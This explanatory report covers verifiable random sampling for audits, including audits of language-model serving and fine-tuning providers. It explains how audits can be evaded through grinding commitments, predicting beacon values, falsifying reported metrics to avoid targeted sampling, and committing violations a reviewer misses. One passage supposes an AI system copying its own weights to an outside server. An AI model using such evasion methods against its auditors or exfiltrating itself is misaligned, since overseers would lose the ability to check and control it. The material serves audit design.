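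The selection in step 4 uses a keyed hash, which takes a secret or random key as well as a message. In one mode, the program computes a keyed hash for each record. The key is the beacon value, and the message is h combined with the record's own hash. The program reads the result as a number between 0 and 2⁶⁴ and selects the record if the number falls in the lowest tenth of that range, so the sample size varies around 100. In the other mode, the program derives a seed from the beacon value and h for a shuffle that picks exactly 100 records. Either way, anyone with the receipt can repeat the calculation, even after the servers have shut down.

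The signed anchor makes every server use the same round without consulting the others. If each server instead used the next round after a commitment arrived, a commitment that reached one server at 12:00:02.9 and another at 12:00:03.1 would get two different samples, and the inspectee could show whichever it preferred. For the same reason, a server that receives the commitment too late must refuse it rather than move it to a later round.

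### Assumptions and test results

NoCherry's guarantees depend on four things (Karamuk and colleagues support them with sketches of arguments, not full proofs):

- Nobody can break the hash function or forge signatures.
- Fewer beacon operators collude than it takes to compute a value early.
- At least one of the servers whose receipts the auditor requires reports arrival times honestly, from a clock within a second of the beacon's schedule.
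- The keyed hash gives results that look random to anyone who had to choose the inputs before the key existed.

The assumption about servers is the easiest to violate. A dishonest server can backdate a commitment that arrived after the draw and still sign a valid receipt. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because the round numbers follow a public schedule and anyone can write an old one. The auditor can name several servers in advance and demand a receipt from each, so that backdating would require all of them to collude. Karamuk and colleagues suggest two improvements. If the inspectee had to sign the beacon's value for round a, not just the round number, the signature would prove that it was made after that round. An outside timestamp could prove that the commitment existed before round a + 2.

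The test of the anchor used three servers on one local test bed and the live beacon. Without an anchor, artificial delays between the servers split 211 of 420 commitments across two rounds, and the two rounds gave different samples in 208 of those cases. The test with the anchor included 1,890 submissions, many of them deliberately late. The servers accepted 807, all of which used round a + 2.

The drawback is that honest submissions sometimes fail. When the inspectee took its anchor from the round that a public relay listed as the latest, the servers accepted only 70 percent of prompt submissions, because the relay often lagged behind. When the inspectee also checked its own clock, the servers accepted 97 percent, and 126 of 140 commitments reached all three servers in time. The tests did not measure delays between distant servers or the drift of independent clocks.

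For 100,000 records, making the commitment took 200 milliseconds on a laptop and checking a receipt took 119 to 239 milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle. The list of hashes is more of a burden, at 67 bytes per record. A log with 80 million entries, the size that Crosby and Wallach tested, would need a list of more than 5 gigabytes. Using a Merkle root would avoid sending the list, and Karamuk and colleagues mention a Merkle version as future work.

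### Grinding

Although the inspectee cannot choose the beacon value, it can register several commitments to the same records, wait for the beacon, and show the auditor only a receipt whose sample is clean. Changing a salt, the order of the records or a dummy entry produces a new sample, because the selection depends on h. Suppose ten of the inspectee's 1,000 records contain violations. A sample of 100 misses all ten with probability 0.35, and registering five commitments gives it five chances at such a sample. All five commitments can carry the same anchor.

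Cryptographers call this grinding. If the auditor would catch a single attempt with probability P, and the samples are independent, all g attempts turn out badly for the inspectee with probability Pᵍ. At least one is clean with probability

1 − Pᵍ.

For ten violations and five attempts, the chance of escape is 1 − 0.653⁵, or 0.88. The table gives this chance for a 10 percent sample of 1,000 records.

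| Records with violations | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

Five attempts barely help an inspectee with fifty violations, but about 150 would give it an even chance of escaping detection, and a computer can make 150 commitments in a second or so. Grinding also greatly raises the penalty needed for deterrence. Deterring a single violation that has a 10 percent chance of detection requires a penalty of nine times the gain. With five hidden attempts, the chance of detection falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the required penalty rises to 99,999 times the gain.

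The same attack can target a beacon itself. Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025) describe how a party can resample a beacon's output several times, where the protocol allows it, and keep the result that suits it best. They report that many deployed blockchains use beacons with this weakness. NoCherry's beacon doesn't allow resampling, so a party can grind only the commitments.

### One commitment per name

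NoCherry limits repeated commitments by giving each a name made up of the inspectee's public key, the name of a stream of audits and a sequence number. A server registers only one commitment under each name. The auditor fixes the name and the required servers beforehand and demands a receipt from each of those servers for the same commitment.

This works as long as one server is honest. Suppose the auditor requires receipts from three servers, two of which collude with the inspectee. Those two will sign receipts for as many commitments as the inspectee likes, but the third signs only one, so only one commitment can get all three receipts. If more than one server is honest and the inspectee sends them different commitments, no commitment can get all the required receipts and the audit fails.

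The inspectee can still get a second draw. The beacon value is public, so the inspectee knows its sample at 12:00:06, before the auditor has seen a receipt. If it dislikes the sample, it can discard the receipts, claim that one server never answered, and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse is believable because 14 of the 140 commitments in the better test failed to reach all three servers in time.

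The auditor therefore asks the servers directly which commitment they hold under the name. If any server holds one with the inspectee's signature, the audit must use that commitment, and it fails unless the inspectee can complete it. The auditor allows a new name only when every required server answers and none lists the old one. A server cannot use this rule to frame an inspectee, because the auditor ignores entries without the inspectee's signature. But when a server really fails, an honest inspectee loses the audit and gets no second try. A round later than a + 2 would give the inspectee's submissions more time to arrive.

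The name rule does nothing if the inspectee can pick its own names. If the auditor accepts any public key, the inspectee can create many and show only the successful one. In the deployment that Karamuk and colleagues plan, each institution gets one invited account. For a running log, the auditor could set the names a year ahead, such as one for each day, so that a day without a commitment counts as a failed audit.

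### What a predictor would have to break

NoCherry currently accepts only drand, but another beacon could replace it. The sources below differ in what someone would have to do to predict a value and in who could influence it.

| Source | To predict a value | To steer a value |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom generator | Learn the seed | Choose the seed |
| drand | Combine enough operators' key shares, or break the cryptography | Nobody can, once the key exists |
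| Commit and reveal | Learn every participant's secret | Reveal last, or stay silent |
| Delay function | Compute faster than the designers assumed | Do so before contributions close |
| CURBy quantum beacon | Defeat the recording equipment or the physical assumptions | Tamper with records or suppress results |

A pseudorandom generator expands a seed by formula, as Rivest's method does for election audits. Its output may pass every statistical test, but anyone who has the seed can compute all of it. An auditor who generates a year's samples from one seed in January has to keep that seed secret until December. The formula may also have a weakness. Raikwar and Gligoroski recall the backdoor in a generator designed by the US National Security Agency, which damaged public trust in beacons run by a single organisation. NoCherry also uses a pseudorandom formula, but only to expand a fresh beacon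 value after the inspectee has committed, when knowing the seed no longer helps.

### drand

drand is software for running a beacon jointly. A consortium called the League of Entropy operates the main network. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* names Cloudflare, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs, the University of Chile and the Swiss university EPFL as its founders, and gives election audits as one intended use.

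The operators begin by jointly creating a signing key, of which each holds only a share. In each round, every operator uses its share to produce a partial signature on the round number. Once enough partial signatures are published, anyone can combine them into a full signature and check it with the group's public key. The hash of the full signature is the random value. Nobody can influence the result because, as Cloudflare's *randomness generation* explains, the signature is deterministic, so each round has only one valid signature.

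Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, gives the threshold as 12 of 22 nodes in October 2023 and notes that the ceremony and the round number fully determine every future value. In a strict sense, then, next year's values already exist and are unpredictable only because computing them requires twelve shares or a break in the signature scheme. Anyone who assembles twelve shares even once can compute every later value in private.

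drand's *Security Model* recommends that operators renew their shares often. An intruder who has collected seven shares before a renewal cannot add five from after it and get the key. The League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* belongs to a plan for quarterly renewals in 2026. Renewal doesn't change the key itself, however, so it cannot help once somebody has the whole of it.

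An inspectee who knew the value for a future round would not need to register extra commitments. It could try one set of salts after another on its own computer and register only the commitment that gave a clean sample, so the name rule would have nothing to detect. With 1,000 records and a 10 percent sample, hiding ten violations would take about three tries on average, and hiding a hundred would take roughly 70,000, or a few minutes of computing at the speeds reported for NoCherry. Each extra violation makes a clean sample rarer, and hiding 200 would take tens of billions of tries. NoCherry makes this search necessary by including h in the selection. If the beacon value alone decided which positions to draw, the inspectee could commit violations in all 900 unsampled records without any search.

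Attackers with fewer shares can still interfere. According to drand's security model, someone who disables enough other nodes may hold the last partial signature that a round needs. This attacker sees the value first and decides when to release it, but cannot change it. In NoCherry the servers have stopped accepting commitments by then, so a delayed value only postpones the sample. An attacker who keeps too many nodes offline can halt the beacon. Such halts seem to be rare, and the League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page shows 100 percent uptime over 90 days.

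The number of operators can overstate their independence, because they run the same software. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw that entered the code in June 2024 and that a member reported in February 2025. Its potential impact was very high, and the developers issued a new version the day after the report. McClurg says that nobody had exploited the flaw on any major installation, since an attack would have been immediately obvious. An attacker who wants twelve shares would look for a similar flaw that is harder to notice when exploited, instead of breaking into twelve organisations separately.

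The remaining route is mathematical. drand's signatures rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, and the public key is available to everyone. Cloudflare's *Future of drand*, updated in August 2026, still lists quantum-resistant randomness as something to investigate.

### Commit and reveal

A group can also produce a random value without a shared key. *Poster* (Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta, 2023) summarises the classic method. Each participant chooses a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. When all the commitments are in, the participants reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them. Predicting the result requires every secret, so one honest participant is enough to keep it unpredictable until the reveals begin. In this respect the method is stronger than drand, where twelve colluding operators can predict the value.

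The weakness is that participants reveal their numbers one after another. Suppose the last digit of the sum decides which of ten groups of records the auditor will read. Two participants have revealed 4 and 9, and the last one holds 7. If it reveals, the sum is 20 and the auditor reads group 0. If it stays silent and the others go ahead without it, the sum is 13 and the auditor reads group 3. The last participant knows both outcomes and can choose between them.

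This last-revealer attack is a small case of grinding. For the inspectee with ten violations in 1,000 records, a friendly last participant raises the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.57. If the last two participants are friendly, they can choose among four outcomes, which raises it to 0.82. Karamuk and colleagues reject RANDAO, the random source built into the Ethereum blockchain, because the last contributors in each period can also bias it.

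*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) makes it harder for an attacker to reveal last. Each participant hashes its secret twice and publishes the outer hash. The participants then reveal the inner hashes, which together determine a random order for revealing the secrets. Someone still has to go last, but an attacker now needs luck or control of many participants to get that position. Participants also pay a deposit that they stand to lose. Lee and Gee leave rigorous security proofs and an economic analysis to future work.

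The simplest remedy in an audit is to treat a missing secret like a missing record. If the inspectee is one of the participants and failing to reveal its secret counts as a violation, it gains nothing by withholding it. This doesn't deter a participant whose tie to the inspectee nobody knows about.

### Delay functions

Another remedy is to make the result slow to compute, so that the last contributor cannot see it in time to choose a number that changes it. A verifiable delay function takes a set number of steps that must be done in sequence. It has one valid output for each input, and anyone can check that output quickly. In a scheme called Unicorn, participants publish their numbers openly during a fixed window, and the delay function turns the combined numbers into the random value, which nobody knows until after the window has closed.

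A common delay function repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. With N = 33 and a starting value of 2, five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. More processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. But someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32. Since (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 20, 2³² and 2¹² leave the same remainder when divided by 33. 2¹² is 4,096, which leaves 4. With billions of squarings, the shortcut saves nearly all the work. Whoever creates N must therefore discard its factors or use a method in which nobody ever knows them.

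The delay must be long enough to stop an attacker with a faster machine. If contributions stay open for one minute and the attacker computes ten times as fast as everyone else, the delay has to exceed ten minutes on ordinary hardware. Otherwise the attacker can try many candidate contributions in parallel and choose one before the minute ends. Raikwar and Gligoroski also point out that in Unicorn the owner of the fastest processor always learns the result first.

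Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, model an attacker who pays for speed whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost. Using cloud prices, hardware benchmarks and estimates of the profits available on blockchains, they find that many proposed delays of a few seconds are economically insecure under plausible conditions. An audit can use a much longer delay than a blockchain, which needs short delays to keep running. A delay of one day after a one-minute window would defeat even an attacker a thousand times faster than the reference machine, though not one who had found a shortcut.

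Bicorn, a related family of schemes, skips the delay when all participants reveal honestly. Mondal and colleagues point out that a participant who withholds its number can learn the result immediately, while everyone else has to run the slow computation.

### CURBy and the Bell test

All the sources so far rely on secrets or on limits to computation. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) reports a beacon that relies on physics instead. The beacon, the University of Colorado's CURBy, takes its raw numbers from a Bell test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

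A Bell test can be understood as a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who are too far apart to communicate. A referee asks each of them question 0 or question 1, chosen at random, and each answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both got question 1, in which case their answers must differ.

Suppose Alice and Bob choose all their answers in advance. To win the three cases where their answers should match, Alice's answer to question 0 must equal both of Bob's answers, and her answer to question 1 must equal his answer to question 0. All four answers are then the same, so they lose when both get question 1. No plan wins more than three of the four cases, or 75 percent on average. Players who base their answers on measurements of a pair of entangled particles, which quantum physics describes as a single system, can win about 85 percent of the time.

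If the players reliably win more than 75 percent of the time, they cannot have been reading their answers from a list, and nobody else, including the manufacturer of their equipment, can have had such a list. The amount by which they exceed 75 percent also limits how well anyone could have guessed their answers, and statisticians can use that limit to calculate a guaranteed minimum amount of randomness.

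In the NIST experiment, the players are two measuring stations about 110 metres apart. A source between them sends each station one photon of an entangled pair. While the photons travel, each station picks one of two polarisation settings at random (the question) and records whether its detector registers a photon (the answer). Light takes about 370 nanoseconds to cross 110 metres, and a station produces its answer within about 260 nanoseconds, so neither answer can depend on the other station's setting. The experiment uses a version of the test that allows for lost photons. Only about 4 percent of trials contain a pair, but the experiment runs 15 million trials in a minute.

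The raw results are far from uniform, because most trials detect nothing. The analysis has to certify 820 bits of unpredictability, which means roughly that the best guess at the whole record would have at most a 1 in 2⁸²⁰ chance of being right. An extractor then condenses the record into 512 nearly uniform bits, using independent random bits from drand as a seed. The order of events resembles that of the audit. The university publishes the statistical test before NIST takes the data. NIST posts a hash of the data, and the university names a future drand value as the seed before anyone can know it. The parties record each step in separate, linked hash chains.

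The certificate requires no trust in the photon source or the detectors, but it does rest on several assumptions:

- No signal travels faster than light.
- The stations choose their settings independently of the devices under test, apart from a small bias that the analysis allows for.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate. (The researchers measured the building with a tape measure and allowed for an error of a metre. The narrowest margins were still 31 and 49 nanoseconds.)
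- The recording devices are secure, and store each result truthfully.

In its first 40 days, from late October to early December 2023, the beacon produced a 512-bit value in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7 percent. Most failures came from software errors in the devices that record arrival times. The experiment was available for about 17 hours a day because its detectors have to be cooled again daily, and each value normally took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes to produce. This is more than enough for an audit that needs one value a day.

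The assumption about recording matters most to outsiders, because anyone who downloads the data sees only a file of settings and results. Someone who had the settings beforehand could use a computer to write a file that passes the same test, with results they had known for weeks. The physics therefore gives assurance only to people who trust the equipment at the two stations, and everyone else is trusting NIST. Even someone who falsified the record would normally have to wait for the drand seed to learn the final value.

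An auditor can combine sources by hashing a CURBy value with a later drand value, so that anyone trying to predict the sample would have to defeat both. The drand value should come later because a party that controlled CURBy and had already seen the drand value could try CURBy values until one gave the sample it wanted. The servers should also stop accepting commitments before the Bell test starts, since NIST and the university have the raw data minutes before the public sees a result.

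## Sample size, targeting, and the cost of storage and review

Even a sample that nobody could predict may miss every violation if it is too small. The auditor has to decide how many records to draw, whether to favour the ones that look suspicious, and how much to spend on storage and review.

### How many records to draw

Suppose k of the N records in a log contain violations, and the auditor draws m different records at random. The first draw misses every violation with probability (N − k)/N. One clean record is then gone, so the second draw misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. With ten records, two violations and three draws, the chance of missing both violations is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.47, which leaves a chance of 0.53 that the sample includes at least one. The general formula for that chance is

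1 − C(N − k, m)/C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction divides the number of samples that contain only clean records by the number of all possible samples.

Removing a few records from a large log hardly changes the proportion that are bad. If that proportion is f, each draw misses with probability of about 1 − f, and m draws all miss with probability of about (1 − f)ᵐ. This falls to 5 percent when m is about 3/f, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor therefore needs about 300 draws for a 95 percent chance of including a violation when 1 percent of the records are bad, and about 3,000 when 0.1 percent are. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of a large log, so the same 300 are enough for 100,000 records or 100 million.

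The table gives the chance of drawing at least one violation from a log of a million records.

| Records with violations | 300 draws | 3,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.26 | over 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

By the same arithmetic, an auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 draws can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one record in a thousand shows a violation. A log of a million records could still contain nearly a thousand violations.

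The probability of finding a violation depends slightly on whether the auditor draws a fixed number of records or selects each record independently. Karamuk and colleagues compare the two methods for a log of 100 records, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1 percent. Drawing exactly one record finds a bad one with probability 0.50. Selecting each record independently does so with probability 0.395, mainly because more than a third of such samples are empty. When a large log contains few violations, the two methods give nearly the same probability.

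The calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognises every violation drawn. If the reviewer recognises a drawn violation only with probability d, the auditor needs about 3/(f × d) draws. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that sells access to a language model but secretly uses a cheaper one for a tenth of the requests. The auditor's test recognises only 1 percent of the substituted responses, but it raises almost no false alarms. With f = 0.1 and d = 0.01, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 percent chance of catching the company at least once.

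The rule also assumes that one catch is enough. Guo and colleagues would allow up to three flagged requests a day, in case the test wrongly flags an honest company. The dishonest company would also average three a day, so it would exceed the limit on only about a third of days, though it is very unlikely to stay within the limit every day for a month. An auditor who requires four catches and still wants a 95 percent chance of getting them on the first day needs about 7.8/(f × d) draws, or 7,800 in this example.

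### A single grave violation

When there is only one violation (k = 1), the formula reduces to m/N. A sample of 3,000 from a million records then has a 0.003 probability of including the violation, and the deterrence condition requires the loss to be 332 times the gain. For a 95 percent chance of including it, the auditor would have to draw 950,000 records. Sampling therefore works well against a company that cuts corners every day but would probably miss an AI system that copies its own weights to an outside server once.

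When records show how much is at stake, an auditor can set the draw probability for each one accordingly. For example, if the penalty for fraud is a million dollars, the deterrence condition requires a draw probability of only 0.1 percent for a payment that would gain the fraudster 1,000 dollars, but 50 percent for one that would gain a million. The auditor can therefore spend most of the effort on large payments.

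An inspectee who splits a million-dollar fraud into 1,000 payments of 1,000 dollars to avoid detection raises the chance that the auditor draws at least one of the fraudulent records. That chance is now 63 percent, because the log has 1,000 such records, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being drawn. Financial auditors use the same idea in monetary-unit sampling, where they draw individual dollars and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to.

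The method fails when a serious act looks trivial in the log. A payment record shows the amount, but a line of code that opens a back door into a system looks much like any other line. For such acts, the auditor has to look for signs of the violation itself.

### Drawing suspicious records more often

Tax authorities, banks and fraud investigators give more attention to cases that look odd. This can greatly reduce the work of review if violations do look odd, but the inspectee can exploit a selection rule that it knows or can work out. If the auditor examines only payments to new suppliers, for example, the inspectee can make an improper payment through an existing one.

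*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a client check whether an outside server ran the language model the client paid for. The model computes its output in a series of layers, and the server commits to the values that each layer produced. Checking every layer would exceed the client's budget, so a program scores the layers by how strongly they seem to affect the output and selects the best block of consecutive layers that the budget allows.

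In tests with 1,000 attacks per model, each altering a random half of the layers, this selection covered up to 75 percent more of the altered layers than other scoring methods. But the simulated attackers did not know the selection rule. The selection is deterministic, so a server that knows the scores can cheat in any unselected layer without being caught.

Baser and colleagues therefore add a random element. Once the server has published its commitment, the client uses the scored selection with probability γ, and otherwise picks uniformly among all the selections it can afford. If the random pick covers every layer with a probability of at least c, then the client checks any given layer with a probability of at least

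(1 − γ) × c,

even if the server knows the rule, the scores and the budget. With γ = 0.8 and c = 0.10, the favoured layers face a check at least 82 percent of the time and all the others at least 2 percent. One exception is a layer that costs more to check than any verifier's whole budget. For that layer c is zero, and no amount of randomness helps.

A uniform draw would have given 10 percent instead of 2. This loss is unavoidable because the draw probabilities of all N records add up to m, so their average is m/N and the lowest can't be higher than that. Uniform sampling gives every record exactly m/N. If the inspectee knows the rule and gains equally from a violation in any record, no form of targeting does better than a uniform draw. Targeting helps only if the inspectee doesn't know the rule, or if a violation that looks ordinary is harder to commit or worth less.

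### ReplayAudit

In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested targeting on a real computation whose records were committed before the sample was drawn. A client hires a provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on the client's data. In each training step, the provider's computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error (called the loss), and adjusts the model's parameters. The provider might skip steps to save money, use the wrong settings or make up the records. The audit has five phases.

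1. Pre-commit. The client and provider fix the starting model, the settings, the dataset and the sampling rule, and publish a signed description of them.
2. Train and commit. For every step, the provider commits to a record that contains hashes of the state before and after, the batch used, the loss and the size of the parameter change. It also saves the complete state of the training run at regular intervals, as a checkpoint.
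3. Seal. When training ends, the provider publishes the last link of the hash chain and the Merkle root of all the records, and the auditor acknowledges them.
4. Challenge. The first drand value after the seal, hashed together with the end of the chain, determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. Recompute and verify. For each drawn step, the provider hands over the last checkpoint before it and the batches used since. The auditor repeats the training from that checkpoint up to the drawn step and compares every result with the sealed record. Anything missing counts as grounds for rejection.

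Xia and colleagues built most of this, but their working prototype drew its random numbers on the auditor's own machine after the seal instead of taking them from drand.

The draw favours steps that look unusual. The program scores each step using two reported numbers, the change in loss since the previous step and the size of the parameter change. It takes each number's distance from its median over the whole run, divides it by a measure of the typical distance, and adds the two results. The 15 percent of steps with the highest scores form the suspicious stratum. About 80 percent of the draws come from this stratum, and the rest come uniformly from all steps not yet drawn. The provider knows this rule from the beginning.

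In a run of 200 steps with ten draws, the suspicious stratum contains 30 steps. Eight draws come from the stratum, and the other two come from the 192 steps not yet drawn, whether inside or outside it. A violation in the stratum has a 27 percent chance of being drawn and one outside it has a 1 percent chance, whereas a uniform draw would give both 5 percent. The two-stratum draw is more likely than a uniform draw to include a single violation only if the violation has more than a 15 percent chance of being in the stratum, which is the stratum's share of the log.

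Xia and colleagues then measured how often violations fell in the suspicious stratum. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model six times, for 200 steps each, and altered five steps in each run. In three runs they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, which makes the adjustments larger, and 9 of the 15 altered steps fell in the suspicious stratum. In the other three runs they skipped the adjustment, and only 1 of the 15 fell there, fewer than chance would give. The samples are small and the altered steps were at the same positions in every run, so the exact shares mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of violation is large.

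With ten draws, the two-stratum sample had a 64 percent chance of including at least one altered step in each of the learning-rate runs, compared with 23 percent for a uniform sample. For skipped adjustments, the chance was 5 percent in two runs and 30 percent in the third. One captured step out of five was enough for the two-stratum sample to beat uniform sampling, but with none captured it did far worse.

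These figures count only the drawn steps. The auditor also replays the steps leading up to each drawn step and may find a violation among them. Xia and colleagues calculate that, with checkpoints every five steps, ten uniform draws would cover an altered step 55 percent of the time. The two-stratum draw covered a skipped adjustment 15, 55 and 38 percent of the time in the three runs, so it was never better than the uniform draw by this measure.

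#### Audit time

Fewer draws should make an audit faster. To measure the time saved, Xia and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for 100 steps. They calculated how many draws each method needed for a 90 percent chance of drawing an altered step directly, then timed complete audits with those numbers of draws.

| Altered steps | In the suspicious stratum | Draws, uniform | Draws, two-stratum | Time, uniform | Time, two-stratum | Change |
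|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with learning rate × 4 | 2 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| 10 with learning rate × 4 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped | 0 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

In the first row, cutting the number of draws by two-thirds cut the time by only half, because each audit takes time to start and each draw may require several steps of replay.

The savings in the table would be harder to get in practice. Xia and colleagues calculated the number of draws using the positions of the altered steps, which a real auditor would not know. An auditor who chose 12 draws to catch a changed learning rate would be much less likely to catch skipped steps. All the timings also come from audits of one honest training run, mostly with three repetitions each.

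The provider writes the numbers that determine the score, so it can try to lower the score by falsifying them. In another test, Xia and colleagues replaced the reported numbers at the altered steps with ordinary-looking ones. None of the altered steps then landed in the high-score stratum, and two-stratum sampling needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. A false number is itself a violation, but the auditor will find it only by replaying that step. In earlier computer simulations where violations nearly always looked suspicious, two-stratum sampling needed only between a seventh and a fifth as many draws as uniform sampling.

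Xia and colleagues also ran the whole prototype on a seven-billion-parameter model, with three violations planted in 100 steps: a false loss reported at step 19, a false size for the parameter change reported at step 35, and a skipped adjustment at step 51. The random sample contained steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74. The verifier accepted the first seven, rejected step 35 because the provider had reported a change of zero where replay gave 0.085, and stopped there. Step 19 was not in the sample, but the verifier rejected it when the researchers had it check that step directly. Training had taken 363 seconds, and this partial audit took about 145.

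This experiment supports a mixed draw with a uniform part much larger than 20 percent. An auditor can rely on suspicion to find violations that have to leave visible signs, but only the uniform part protects against the others, and a capable inspectee will choose from those.

### What the log costs to keep

A later draw can select any record, so the inspectee has to keep all of them until the review is over. The amount of storage depends almost entirely on how much detail each record holds.

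Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. A trillion tokens, at four bytes each, take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. But text alone may not let an auditor check that the right model produced it, so IMMACULATE has the server also log some of the choices the model made in producing each token. Scores for every possible next token would fill over 100,000 entries, so the server stores only the top-ranked options, typically about 20. Guo and colleagues estimate that this comes to about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. At that rate, a trillion tokens take up about a petabyte, or 250 times as much as the text.

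Storing everything the model computed would be impractical. Baser and colleagues measured 33 mebibytes of intermediate values for one token in LLaMA2-13B, an older and fairly small model. Their commitment to those values takes only 2 bytes per token, but the server must still be able to produce the values when the client asks for them.

The table is based on an assumed storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly the list price at large cloud companies in recent years for files that can be read immediately. Archives that take hours to retrieve a file have cost about a twentieth as much.

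| What the log keeps | Per token | Per trillion tokens | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only (Baser and colleagues) | 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | $40 |
| Text | 4 bytes | 4 terabytes | $80 |
| Text with top-ranked choices (Guo and colleagues) | about 1 kilobyte | 1 petabyte | $20,000 |
| All intermediate values | 33 mebibytes | 35 exabytes | $690 million |

An inspectee can store less if the auditor recomputes more. In Xia and colleagues' figures for a 200-step training run, checkpoints every 10 steps take up 0.77 gibibytes, and the auditor replays an average of 5.5 steps per draw. Checkpoints every 100 steps take up only 0.11 gibibytes, but the auditor replays an average of 50.5 steps per draw. Since storage costs less than computing, frequent checkpoints are usually the better choice.

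The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be kept for at least six months, and their technical documentation for ten years. US rules require securities brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. Storing the text from a trillion tokens for six months costs $480 at the price above, and storing IMMACULATE's more detailed logs for six months costs $120,000. Keeping those logs for ten years would cost $2.4 million, or about $120,000 in an archive.

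IMMACULATE lets the server delete a record after a set time if nobody has asked for an audit, so the auditor has to fix the deletion date in advance and draw the sample well before it.

### What review costs

To compare storage with review, suppose the trillion tokens are divided into 500 million records of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, each. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to read and judge a record, each record costs $10 to review. A sample of 3,000 then costs $30,000 and takes 500 hours.

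Using a strong model as the reviewer could plausibly cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If the model reads 3,000 tokens per record, including a page or two of instructions, and writes a 500-token verdict, each record costs 2.75 cents to review and the whole sample costs about $83.

Making records checkable adds overhead for every record, not only the ones drawn. Guo and colleagues measured a loss of 0.3 to 1.0 percent of a server's output from logging and committing. ReplayAudit has a larger overhead, adding 13 to 50 percent to the training time of Xia and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model. The auditor can compare results bit by bit only if the training computation gives exactly the same answer each time, and the slower software that guarantees this accounted for nearly all of the added time. Hashing and committing added less than 1 percent.

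The audit can also be slow. In IMMACULATE, the server must prove to the auditor that it computed a response correctly, without revealing the model. Generating this proof in a protected processor took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the response. Proving 3,000 responses would take as much machine time as producing 1.2 to 2.7 million, which is under 0.3 percent of one day's load for a service that answers a billion requests a day.

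The next table combines these for the log of a trillion tokens, assuming that a million tokens cost $5 to produce and that machine time costs the same in the protected processor as elsewhere.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keeping the text for six months | $480 |
| Keeping IMMACULATE's logs for six months | $120,000 |
| Losing 1 percent of output to logging | $50,000 |
| Proving 3,000 responses | $12,000 to $27,000 |
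| People reading 3,000 records | $30,000 |
| An AI reviewer reading 3,000 records | $83 |
| An AI reviewer reading all 500 million records | $13.75 million |
| People reading all 500 million records | $5 billion |

If the log holds only text, human review costs about sixty times as much as storage. With IMMACULATE's more detailed logs, storage becomes the largest cost for a sample of this size, unless the inspectee moves the logs to an archive. Longer records increase the share spent on human review. A coding agent can easily produce 200,000 tokens in one session, and if a person needs two hours to follow it, reviewing 3,000 such sessions costs $360,000. AI review would cost about $3,000.

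An auditor who spends $30,000 can have people read 3,000 records or have an AI reviewer read about 1.1 million. If the AI recognises violations as well as a person does, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of catching anything that occurs in more than one record in 360,000, compared with one in a thousand for human reviewers. Even if the AI recognised just 1 percent of the violations in its sample, it would be expected to catch more of them than people who recognised every one in their smaller sample.

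That last comparison overstates the AI reviewer's effectiveness because it treats d as an average. An inspectee that knows which violations the reviewer overlooks will commit those, and for them d may be close to zero no matter how many records the reviewer reads. Even the larger sample also has only a 0.2 percent chance of including a single violation among 500 million records.

The natural compromise is to have the AI reviewer read a large random sample and send what it flags to people. This brings targeting back, because the AI reviewer chooses which records people read based on what it finds suspicious. People should therefore also read a random sample of the records it did not flag, or nobody will learn what it overlooks.

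### The privacy cost of keeping everything

An auditor may read only 3,000 of 500 million records, but the inspectee has to keep all 500 million in readable form. If the records are conversations with a chatbot, they include medical questions, business plans and confessions. That makes the log worth stealing, and a court can order the inspectee to hand it over, but the storage price per gigabyte doesn't include these risks.

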